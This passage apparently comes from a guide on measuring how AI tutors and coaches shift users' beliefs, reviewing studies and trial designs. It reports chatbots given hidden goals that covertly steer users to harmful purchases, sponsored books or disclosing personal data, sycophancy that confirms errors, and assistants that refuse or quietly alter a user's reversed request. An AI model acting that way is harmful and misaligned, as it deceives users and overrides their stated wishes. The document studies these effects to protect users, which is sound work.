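People also respond to how an answer sounds. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) examined how much detail an answer gave and how confident it sounded. Each of 304 Americans judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions of the kind people post in online debates. They rated each statement on a slider from 0 percent (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 percent (certainly true, or completely agree), read an AI response, and then rated the statement again.

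Brief responses contained one fact and one source, while detailed ones contained at least two of each, plus statistics. Some responses hedged with words such as "might", some used emphatic words such as "undoubtedly", and some did neither. The AI was always right about factual claims, although participants did not know this. It supported participants' opinions half the time and opposed them the other half.

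The researchers measured change in two ways. They subtracted 50 from each rating, so that a negative number meant doubt and a positive one meant belief. If x₁ is the first rating, x₂ the second, and a is 1 when the AI supports the claim and −1 when it opposes it, then

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁).

A positive result means the person moved towards the AI. A belief switch occurs when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, meaning the person has changed sides.

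Suppose a student thinks a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true, and the tutor supports it. If the student moves to 45 percent, their belief has shifted by 15 points, but they still think the claim is probably false. If they move to 60 percent, their belief has shifted by 30 points and they have switched sides. An evaluator who asked only whether the student had switched sides would miss the first shift. In the experiment, people moved towards the AI's position without switching sides in 38 percent of responses, becoming either surer of a view it supported or less sure of one it opposed. They switched to the AI's side in another 21 percent.

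Detailed answers moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's view on the 100-point scale, after adjustment for other factors, and made them more likely to change sides. Answers that neither hedged nor insisted moved people the most, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic answers and 10.6 for hedged ones. Emphatic answers did not make people significantly more likely to change sides than hedged answers did.

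The model's normal tone influenced people most. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model left out words such as "might" and "possibly" unless asked to include them, so they used its ordinary answers for the middle condition. A designer who searches transcripts for pushy language would therefore overlook the most influential tone.

People moved further when their first opinion was weak. Students starting a new subject are usually in this position, and may have no firm view on whether the Seattle strike was wise. Opinions moved by 10.9 points, compared with 15.4 for beliefs about facts. If a tutor gives the date of the strike and its verdict on the strike in the same plain, detailed voice, the student has little reason to treat the two differently. A coach runs a similar risk when it explains a lapse, because a guess such as "You drink when you feel lonely" sounds like a finding in that voice.

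Hedging every answer would not solve this, because people moved away from the AI's position more often after hedged answers (22.7 percent of cases) than after answers in the ordinary tone (17.6 percent). On the factual questions, this meant moving away from the truth. Wu and colleagues recommend matching the tone to how certain the answer is, though they add that a model's true uncertainty is hard to estimate. Following this recommendation, the history tutor would give the dates plainly and present the verdict as something historians dispute.

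The experiment has limits that matter for tutoring. Participants read one prepared response to each claim and could not ask questions. They also always read an AI response before rating a claim a second time, so the study cannot show how much the ratings would have changed without one. The comparisons between tones are more reliable than the total changes in ratings, because any change that would have happened anyway should be about the same for each tone.

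### The operator's interests

The routes described so far don't require bad intent. An operator can also influence users deliberately by adding a line to the system prompt, such as an instruction to favour its own paid plan. The instruction can affect every recommendation without being mentioned in any of them.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested hidden aims of this kind on 233 people. Half of the study covered purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop), and half covered personal troubles (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). Participants read about an imaginary user and four options, one of them clearly best. The poor purchases were a product that probably did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one that was cheap at first but required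 a subscription. The poor responses to personal troubles were withdrawing, venting without reflection and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns with one of three assistants built on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The first assistant tried to serve the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards one of the poor options. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

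| Assistant | Moved to a harmful purchase | Moved to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 percent of cases | 12.8 percent |
| Hidden aim | 61.4 percent | 42.3 percent |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6 percent | 41.5 percent |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8 percent for purchases with the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent with the assistant that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both.

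The list of tactics added almost nothing, which shows that an operator does not need expertise in manipulation. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough, but that goes slightly too far, because the assistant without the list still received the participant's personality traits, a points system that rewarded successful steering, and an instruction to consider the person's vulnerabilities. An assistant told only to mention a product might do less harm.

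Users were poor at detecting manipulation. In the personal scenarios, 86 percent of those with the hidden-aim assistant found it helpful, almost the same as the 87 percent for the neutral one. Some participants suggested, without being asked, that the assistant had ulterior motives. With the two manipulative assistants, 13 and 29 percent did so when discussing purchases, but only 8 and 10 percent when discussing personal troubles. Users may therefore be less suspicious of a coach than of a shopping assistant. However, the scenarios were imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own money or friendships.

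*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic choice and newer models. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books had secretly been marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent of people chose one. With a chatbot that also listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 percent did, which was not a significant increase. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 percent did. The instruction to persuade, rather than the conversation itself, was therefore the main cause of the increase.

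The chatbots relied heavily on omission. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book, and they often attached warnings to the alternatives or described them flatly. These two habits were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, ahead of praise for the sponsored book. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, but it suggests that an evaluator should read what an assistant writes about the options it does not recommend. A tutor could favor its operator's paid course without writing a false or pushy sentence, by describing the course in a paragraph and a free textbook in one line.

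Labelling the sponsored books and warning people in advance lowered the figure only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent weakened the influence but made it harder to detect. In that condition, 40.7 percent of people chose a sponsored book, and fewer than 15 percent reported noticing any bias.

Most participants did not regret their choice. Only about a third kept the book when offered a dollar instead, but that share did not differ significantly between conditions. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade. These results would give an operator only weak evidence that the steering did no harm, because many people will like a decent book whoever chose it, and the book was free, unlike a subscription that replaces a free sleep programme.

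A user can sometimes expose this kind of steering with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on earlier work in which most of 23 leading models, after a mild nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, and tests what users could say to avoid the sponsored option. The best short request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. A designer can use the same request as a test. If a coach recommends one sleep tracker in conversation but a neutral table of the same trackers favours another, the instructions are probably biasing the advice.

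Operators may want information as well as money. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that differed in their model and system prompt. Chatbots instructed to collect personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective chatbots were sympathetic and supportive, and their users perceived little more privacy risk than users of ordinary ones.

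This result is difficult for coaches, because a good coach is sympathetic and needs some personal facts. Warmth alone is not evidence of misuse. A designer can instead list the facts that the goal requires and check whether the coach asks for others. A sleep coach needs to know when the user goes to bed, but it rarely needs their employer's name. The evaluator can also ask users who they think will see what they tell the coach, and compare their answers with the operator's actual practice.

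There is less evidence on dependence. Sabour and colleagues warn that a coach could encourage people to withdraw from friends to make itself more necessary, and they showed that an assistant can make withdrawal look more attractive. But they did not measure whether users came to rely on the assistant. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists excessive follow-up questions among the manipulative features of chatbots. Tutors ask follow-up questions for good reasons, so counting them proves little. It is more informative to check whether the questions continue after the student has solved several problems unaided.

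### Telling the routes apart

A single reply can influence a user's beliefs in several ways at once. For example, a coach may describe its operator's programme at length, in a plain and confident voice, and offer to write the user's reasons for joining. When a measured belief has changed, the designer can look for the cause by changing one part of the product at a time and generating new replies to the same messages.

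A designer can remove everything except the teaching instructions from the system prompt to see what the operator's other instructions contribute to any slant. If a slant remains, the designer can replace the model or compare the lesson with a human-written account to help tell whether it comes from the model's training. Adding a hint of the user's politics to the messages shows how much the assistant changes its replies to suit them. These comparisons show only how the replies change, so the designer still has to ask users about their beliefs.

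| Route | In a tutor | In a coach | Belief to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting and framing true facts | A strike lesson gives three paragraphs to grievances and one line to disruption | A weekly summary opens with the lapses every time | Approval of present-day strikes; "I am a weak person" |
| Supplying the user's words | An essay helper completes "In my view" | The coach drafts the user's reasons for quitting | Opinion on the essay topic, recorded before writing begins; the reasons the user gives unprompted |
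| Detail and confident tone | A disputed verdict sounds as certain as a date | A guess about why the user lapsed sounds like a finding | How sure the user is, from 0 to 100 |
| Operator's sales | The tutor describes a paid course fully and a free textbook briefly | The coach favours one tracker, supplement or subscription | "I need this product to reach my goal" |
| Operator's interest in continued use | Questions continue after the student can work alone | The coach presents itself as the only one who understands | "I cannot manage without this assistant" |
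| Operator's interest in data | The tutor asks about family or health during an algebra lesson | Sympathetic questions go beyond what the goal requires | Who the user thinks will see their answers |
| Agreement with the user | The tutor endorses the student's political reading of the strike | The coach confirms a harsh view the user holds of themselves | Strength of the view the user arrived with |

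## Controlling agreement, memory and reliance over repeated sessions

If a tutor agrees once with a student's political reading of the Seattle strike, the student may forget it by the next day, but a term of weekly lessons gives the tutor many more chances to agree. If the tutor keeps notes, it can adapt its lessons to the student's mistakes, which should help the student learn, but it can also adapt its account of history to the student's politics. A user who talks to a coach every evening for months can start taking every problem to it.

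### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, so a slight preference among raters can become a consistent pattern in the assistant's replies. For example, if raters choose praise for a student's essay only slightly more often than criticism of its argument, training will still make praise more likely in reply to every similar request.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

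Naveed and Fain (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026) measured how far approval and accuracy can diverge. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. One put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were agreeable to different degrees. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version gave the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most agreeable version 8.7 percent.

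The researchers then had 200 people discuss contested policies with one of the four versions. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. An operator that chose its system prompt by satisfaction scores would therefore have rejected the most accurate version. The two agreeable versions scored no better than the ordinary one, so asking for more flattery would have brought the operator no detectable gain.

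### Why confirming a mistake is influence

Suppose a student suspects that a decimal with more digits is always larger. The tutor calls this a good observation and offers three examples: 0.75 is more than 0.5, 0.38 is more than 0.2, and 0.91 is more than 0.6. The examples are all correct, but the student leaves more certain of a mistaken rule.

The effect can be large even on a student who reasons well. Suppose the student considers the mistaken rule and the correct one equally likely, and the longer decimal is actually larger in half of randomly chosen pairs. Three random pairs in a row are certain to fit the mistaken rule if it is true, but have only a 1 in 8 chance of fitting it if it is false. After seeing three pairs that fit, a student who assumes the tutor picked them at random should raise the probability of the mistaken rule from 50 to about 89 percent. But the tutor picked pairs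 that fit the rule, so they were no evidence for it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out the general case. A user who sees an example d updates their belief in each hypothesis h by the usual rule,

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h).

This is sound if the example comes from the world at large. A sycophantic assistant instead draws it from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the hypothesis the user has just stated. Each user then becomes more confident in their own hypothesis, but the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users stays unchanged. An evaluator who measured only the average signed shift would therefore find no influence, even though the assistant has raised users' confidence and withheld examples that might have changed their minds.

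Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, so most hypotheses, such as "numbers that go up by two", were too narrow. After each guess, GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence. With the ordinary model, 5.9 percent of people found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The confidence comparison is less exact because more people in the random group left before giving a final rating. The puzzle also had low stakes.

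The experiment by Bo and colleagues is closer to tutoring. Twenty-four students who were new to machine learning used two chatbots to fix faulty models. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the endorsing chatbot, students corrected fewer misconceptions, followed more unhelpful advice and ended up with worse models. Yet 71 percent noticed no difference between the two, so a tutor's operator cannot count on students to report the problem.

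### Sycophantic advice and judgement

A coach hears about the user's life as well as their habits. The woman who wanted to drink less mentioned snapping at her children on Saturday mornings. If the coach replies that anyone would lose patience with children that loud, it takes away one of her own reasons for cutting down.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested such replies in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI for eight rounds. Those who had the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who had the other version. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger when people only read a reply about an imaginary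 conflict.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain its effect. The study recorded what people intended to do. Some of the difference between the two versions may come from the non-sycophantic one challenging people.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by comparing sycophantic AI with a neutral version that took no side. In the longest experiment, 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal matters, such as relationships and habits, with an AI every other day for three weeks. Users of the neutral AI preferred to take problems to friends and family, and this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point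 scale among users of the sycophantic AI. These users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

The software erased the history after each conversation, so an assistant can compete with friends and family without remembering earlier conversations. Users may also choose such an assistant. When 500 other people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

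### How memory changes agreement and mirroring

Researchers at MIT and Penn State University tested how a user's conversation history affects a model's responses (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*). For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and measured agreeableness and political mirroring separately.

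The agreeableness test used ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
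|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 percent | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 percent | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 percent | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 percent | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 percent | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for some of its effect. Unrelated artificial conversations also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so content was not the only cause. All five models now have successors. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that memory does not have to make a model more agreeable.

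Mirroring, by contrast, varied with how accurately the model could infer a student's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference. But the match was a quarter to half a point closer when the model could infer a student's views very accurately than when it could not infer them at all.

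A tutor may therefore become more agreeable with any student it keeps a profile of, but mirror political views only when it can infer them. Students express more political opinions to a history tutor than to an algebra tutor, so the history tutor has more to mirror. Jain and colleagues did not test whether the mirroring changed anyone's beliefs.

### What personalisation did over five days

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's September 2026 trial of how giving an AI personal information about its users affects them. In the trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and the control group's had no personal information.

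Neither kind of personalisation detectably increased how close people felt to the AI, how much they regretted sharing, how intimate they said their conversations were, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance. All three groups felt closer to the AI and found it more useful as the week went on, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation. However, every group used an AI, so the trial cannot show how these answers would have changed without one.

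The groups did differ in their willingness to follow the AI's advice. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 SD. The memory group's AI had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Willingness then rose in every group, fastest in the questionnaire group.

People also revealed more about themselves as the week went on, and the number of personal details in their messages grew faster in the memory group. That group didn't report sharing more than the others did, so a survey alone would have missed the difference.

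By the end, people in all groups were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the control and memory groups, but in the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts had not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, but they did not test this explanation. Both personalised groups were also less likely than the control group, at the end, to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

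### When the model's own views drift

A long conversation can change the assistant's answers as well as the user's beliefs, because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases. After reading long political texts that opposed its position, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2 percent of political questions. The shifts after ordinary web research were much smaller, from 1.7 percent for GPT-5 to 10.8 percent for Grok 4.

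The debates probably overstate how much drift happens in lessons, because the other model was trying to persuade and the researchers chose safety questions on which models disagreed. But a student who spends an hour arguing that the strike was a disaster, or uploads a long partisan book about it, might end up with a tutor that presents this view as settled. To check for drift, an operator can copy a long conversation, ask the copy a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those from a new conversation. The operator should ask each question several times, because a model's answers also vary by chance.

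### When the past overrides the present request

A sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an assistant relies so heavily on its picture of the user that it resists or alters a new request.

In Yang's tests, six models each spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee. The simulated executive then reversed course and asked for a letter or announcement putting the new decision into effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier discussion, the five models Yang could retest complied every time. Some of the models that complied also made unrequested changes to the message, mostly apologetic or conciliatory wording, in 71 of the 197 documents they produced.

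Yang then studied the effect on 360 people, using an imaginary investment and an assistant with scripted replies. Participants first wrote a letter supporting the investment with the assistant, and later asked it for a letter cancelling their commitment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the commitment, and didn't point out the change. Forty-five of the 60 sent that letter, and 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The 60 were no more likely to think the assistant had tried to change their minds than people whose assistant had written what they asked for.

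A coach could do the same to the woman who decides to keep her Friday pints. She asks for a new plan covering weekdays only, and the coach, which has months of notes about her old goal, writes one that skips Fridays "for now". It should write the plan she asked for and tell her about any concern separately. It could ask permission to raise the concern first, but in Yang's experiment only 60.7 percent of people sent their letter when the assistant paused to ask, compared with 88.3 percent when it complied. Designers should save that step for requests with serious consequences.

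Users sometimes want an earlier instruction to override a later request. Yang describes a programmer who had told an assistant never to write complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. A tutor can offer the same arrangement, provided that the student sets the rule and can cancel it.

### What to store and when to start afresh

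Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, show how notes can preserve a user's mistake. In their simulated conversations, a user voiced a misconception, and a model later answered a related question. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from the right answer to the user's mistaken one 1.6 percent of the time when it had the full conversation, and 40.2 percent of the time when it had notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. The increases were much smaller on scientific questions. The increases seem to occur mainly because such systems save the user's claims and drop the corrections.

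A tutor's notes should therefore record the correction next to the error. The user's retraction is especially useful to record. In conversations where the assistant had objected to the misconception, Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions was 42.1 percent when the user maintained it and 6.9 percent when the user accepted the correction. A tutor could ask the student to restate the corrected rule and save the student's answer. This takes an extra turn, and some students will repeat the rule just to move on, so the tutor should also set a problem that tests it.

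An assistant's notes on a user should include the date of each goal, so that the assistant doesn't treat an old goal as the current one. The notes should leave out opinions on politics or religion unless the user asks the assistant to remember them. This makes the assistant's help less relevant in some cases, such as when a coach has no record that a user is fasting for Ramadan. Letting users read and edit the notes reduces this problem, though few may do so.

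Before releasing an assistant, operators can test how it handles its saved memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) checks whether an assistant ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes false memories, as when a student says "You told me I'd mastered fractions" but the tutor never said so.

Starting each session afresh removes both old opinions and accumulated drift. In *PersistBench* (2026), emptying five models' memories reduced sycophancy substantially, but about 30 percent of replies still failed the test. A tutor could begin each lesson as a new conversation with only a short record of progress, and answer disputed questions without any profile of the student. Users would have to repeat themselves more often. A coach must still carry over medical warnings, such as a history of seizures during alcohol withdrawal.

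### How to disagree

Naveed and Fain found that disagreement lowers approval, but they could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or its tone. A designer can at least improve the tone. The tutor might ask the decimals student, "Your rule works for 0.75 and 0.5. Does it work for 0.5 and 0.25?" The student can check the answer without taking the tutor's word for it.

The results from the number puzzle suggest going further and drawing examples from a prepared list, regardless of the student's theory. More people found the rule when they saw random sequences than when they saw sequences chosen to contradict their guesses, which led only 14.1 percent to the rule. But random sequences also sharply reduced people's confidence, which could make a nervous student give up. The tutor should explain that being less sure is a normal step towards finding a better rule.

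A general instruction to challenge the user can also lead an assistant to influence users in ways they did not ask for. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version did not change people's opinions detectably more often than the ordinary one, but it moved them further towards disagreeing with the policies under discussion, such as a four-day working week. Designers should tell the assistant to correct errors in target and supporting beliefs, and to leave the user's politics alone unless the user wants to discuss them. The assistant should still correct false factual claims, such as a wrong date that a student's political argument depends on.

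### Tracking reliance and tapering help

Heavy use alone is a poor sign of dependence, because a student may use the tutor every night before an exam and stop the day after. The following signs are more informative, though each can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| The student asks for help before attempting problems of a kind they have already solved alone | Tiredness, or a long gap since the last lesson |
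| The user asks the coach to approve small decisions that they used to make alone | A recent lapse or a change of medicine |
| The user says they now take fewer problems to friends, family or professionals | A move to a new city |
| Messages contain more personal details that the goal does not require | The user enjoys chatting |
| The user expects to fail without the assistant, despite recent success alone | Earlier failed attempts |

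An operator needs to both survey users and count the personal details in their messages, since people in the DeepMind trial did not notice that they were sharing more. Counting these details means processing private messages, so the operator should tell users about it, keep only the totals and let them refuse.

Tapering support gives users practice at managing alone and reduces the risk that they lose skills or confidence once the assistant is gone. A tutor can gradually give fewer hints and set more problems to solve without help. A coach and a smoker might agree on daily messages for the first month, weekly ones for the next two, and after that only when the smoker asks. The coach can also encourage the smoker to name a friend to call when a craving comes.

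If help ends too soon, the smoker may relapse or turn to a general chatbot that never tapers. The schedule should depend on progress as well as time, and the smoker should be able to restart daily messages without giving a reason. Tapering also reduces use and perhaps subscriptions, which gives the operator a reason to keep finding that users aren't ready. Setting the conditions for reducing help at the start, and showing them to the user, makes it harder for the operator to delay tapering for that reason. None of these experiments tested a tapering schedule, so an operator should compare several before making one standard.

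## Running a controlled trial that measures both goal progress and belief change

An operator choosing between two tapering schedules, or between any two versions of a tutor or coach, needs to know how each affects users' progress and their other beliefs. A randomised trial can measure both in the same participants. The operator lists the beliefs to track, chooses comparison groups, and questions everyone before and after the lesson or coaching without revealing the purpose of some questions. Weeks later, it questions them again and then explains the whole study.

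Google DeepMind followed most of these steps in its trials of AI manipulation, which are a useful model. However, it did not measure participants' progress towards goals they had set themselves, and the chatbot it tested had secret instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation trials

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues, reports nine studies of public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning about the topic. In the policy studies, they considered a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as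 a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

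Afterwards, participants could use part of a bonus payment to act on their view, by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen fund or buying a trial of their chosen supplement. All of these were fictitious, but participants did not know this when they decided. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot with covert goal | Chatbot with covert goal and cues |
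|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: view became much stronger | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: view became much stronger | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: view became much stronger | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: bought a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

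The figures for changing sides cover only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot. The figures for stronger views cover people who began neutral or in agreement, and count those who moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

The chatbots had the largest effect in finance, where they outperformed the cards on both belief measures and on investment. In policy, they changed more beliefs than the cards did, but chance could explain the difference in donations. In health, only the chatbot with manipulative cues persuaded significantly more people to change sides than the cards did, and the chatbot without those cues strengthened fewer views than the cards.

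The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In finance, the odds ratio for changing sides was 3.44 for the chatbot with cues, but people were less than twice as likely to change sides (65 percent versus 35 percent).

Some of the gap between domains probably comes from the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and they strengthened 58 percent of views, compared with 17 percent for the finance cards. The chatbot therefore had more room to outperform the cards in finance. Akbulut and colleagues also note that participants found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, perhaps because of built-in safeguards on health topics.

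Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in five of the 12 listed in the paper's appendix. Americans were more likely than Britons to harden their views on policy and to donate. Indians were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, although fewer of them hardened those views. But the researchers combined card readers with chatbot users in these comparisons, so the results do not show where the chatbot had the greatest advantage over the cards. People in one country may donate more readily whatever they have read. An operator with students in several countries should compare the tutor with its control group separately in each country.

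In the policy studies, the researchers also had a language model search the chatbots' replies for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal. Yet the two versions changed about as many participants' views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on institutions were associated with more. These are correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting. Still, an evaluator cannot infer a tutor's influence from a count of such cues.

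Google uses a smaller trial of this kind in its release decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both outperformed flashcards on most measures but did not differ significantly from each other, and Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for dangerous manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) continues to assess harmful manipulation. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that the company was releasing all the materials needed to run the human studies, so an operator can adapt them. She cautioned that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

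### Listing the beliefs to track

The operator of a history tutor can take the target beliefs from the syllabus and test them with exam questions. To measure supporting beliefs, it can ask students to predict their scores, then compare the predictions with the actual scores.

Side beliefs take more work to measure, because a standard political questionnaire may miss the opinions that a particular lesson affects. The operator can generate several dozen lessons from typical student questions and ask readers with different politics which present-day opinions each lesson might change. For a lesson on the Seattle strike, readers might name opinions about the right to strike, the power of unions and the use of troops against protesters. The operator should also measure beliefs about the tutor, such as whether its account needs checking.

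It also helps to ask about an opinion that the lesson should not affect, such as whether governments should spend more on space exploration. If students with the tutor change that opinion too, the cause may be something other than the lesson's content, such as a greater tendency to agree with any statement.

For a sleep coach, a wrist sensor and a diary can track progress, and the side beliefs might include "I cannot sleep without this coach" and "I need the paid plan". Offering to continue the subscription at the user's expense would test whether the belief about the paid plan affects behaviour, much as Google DeepMind's bonus payments did.

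Before recruiting anyone, the operator should publish the list, the main comparison and the rule it will use to decide. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides 33 guidelines that researchers can use as a checklist at this stage. Some cover whether to randomise individuals or groups and how to keep one group from being exposed to what another receives. If students in the same class have different tutors, they may show each other their lessons, so randomising whole classes may be safer.

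### Choosing comparison groups

Every estimate of influence is a difference between groups, so its meaning depends on what the comparison group did.

| Comparison group | What the comparison can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | The total effect of studying this subject with this tutor | Whether the facts, the tutor's slant or the use of AI caused a shift |
| Static text | Whether the tutor shifts opinions more than a particular written account | Which account is slanted, or whether conversation itself made the difference |
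| Human tutor | Whether the tutor shifts opinions more than human teaching does | What causes any extra shift |
| Unrelated chat with the same assistant | The effect of the lesson's content, apart from that of using AI | Whether using the assistant changes trust in AI |

The simplest comparison is with students who get no lesson, but it will make almost any good tutor look influential. Students who learn about low wages in 1919 may reconsider their views on strikes, and they would have done so if they had learned about the wages from a book instead.

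A static text separates some of that ordinary learning from the tutor's own contribution, but the operator has to choose the text carefully. In the health trials, Google DeepMind's cards took the same side as the chatbot. This was a demanding test of whether conversation adds anything to one-sided reading, but the results understate how far the chatbot moved people compared with no information. To detect slant, the operator should use an account that historians with different views have agreed is fair, and should give both groups the same amount of time.

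A group with human tutors, like the one in *StudentBench*, is expensive but sets a useful standard for what is acceptable. Students who share a tutor may shift their opinions together, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 students with separate tutors. To account for this, statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of students per tutor and r is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tutors. With 20 students per tutor and r of 0.05, the trial needs 1.95 times as many students in that group. One or two tutors would be too few however many students they taught, because the trial could not separate the effect of human tutoring from the effect of those tutors' opinions.

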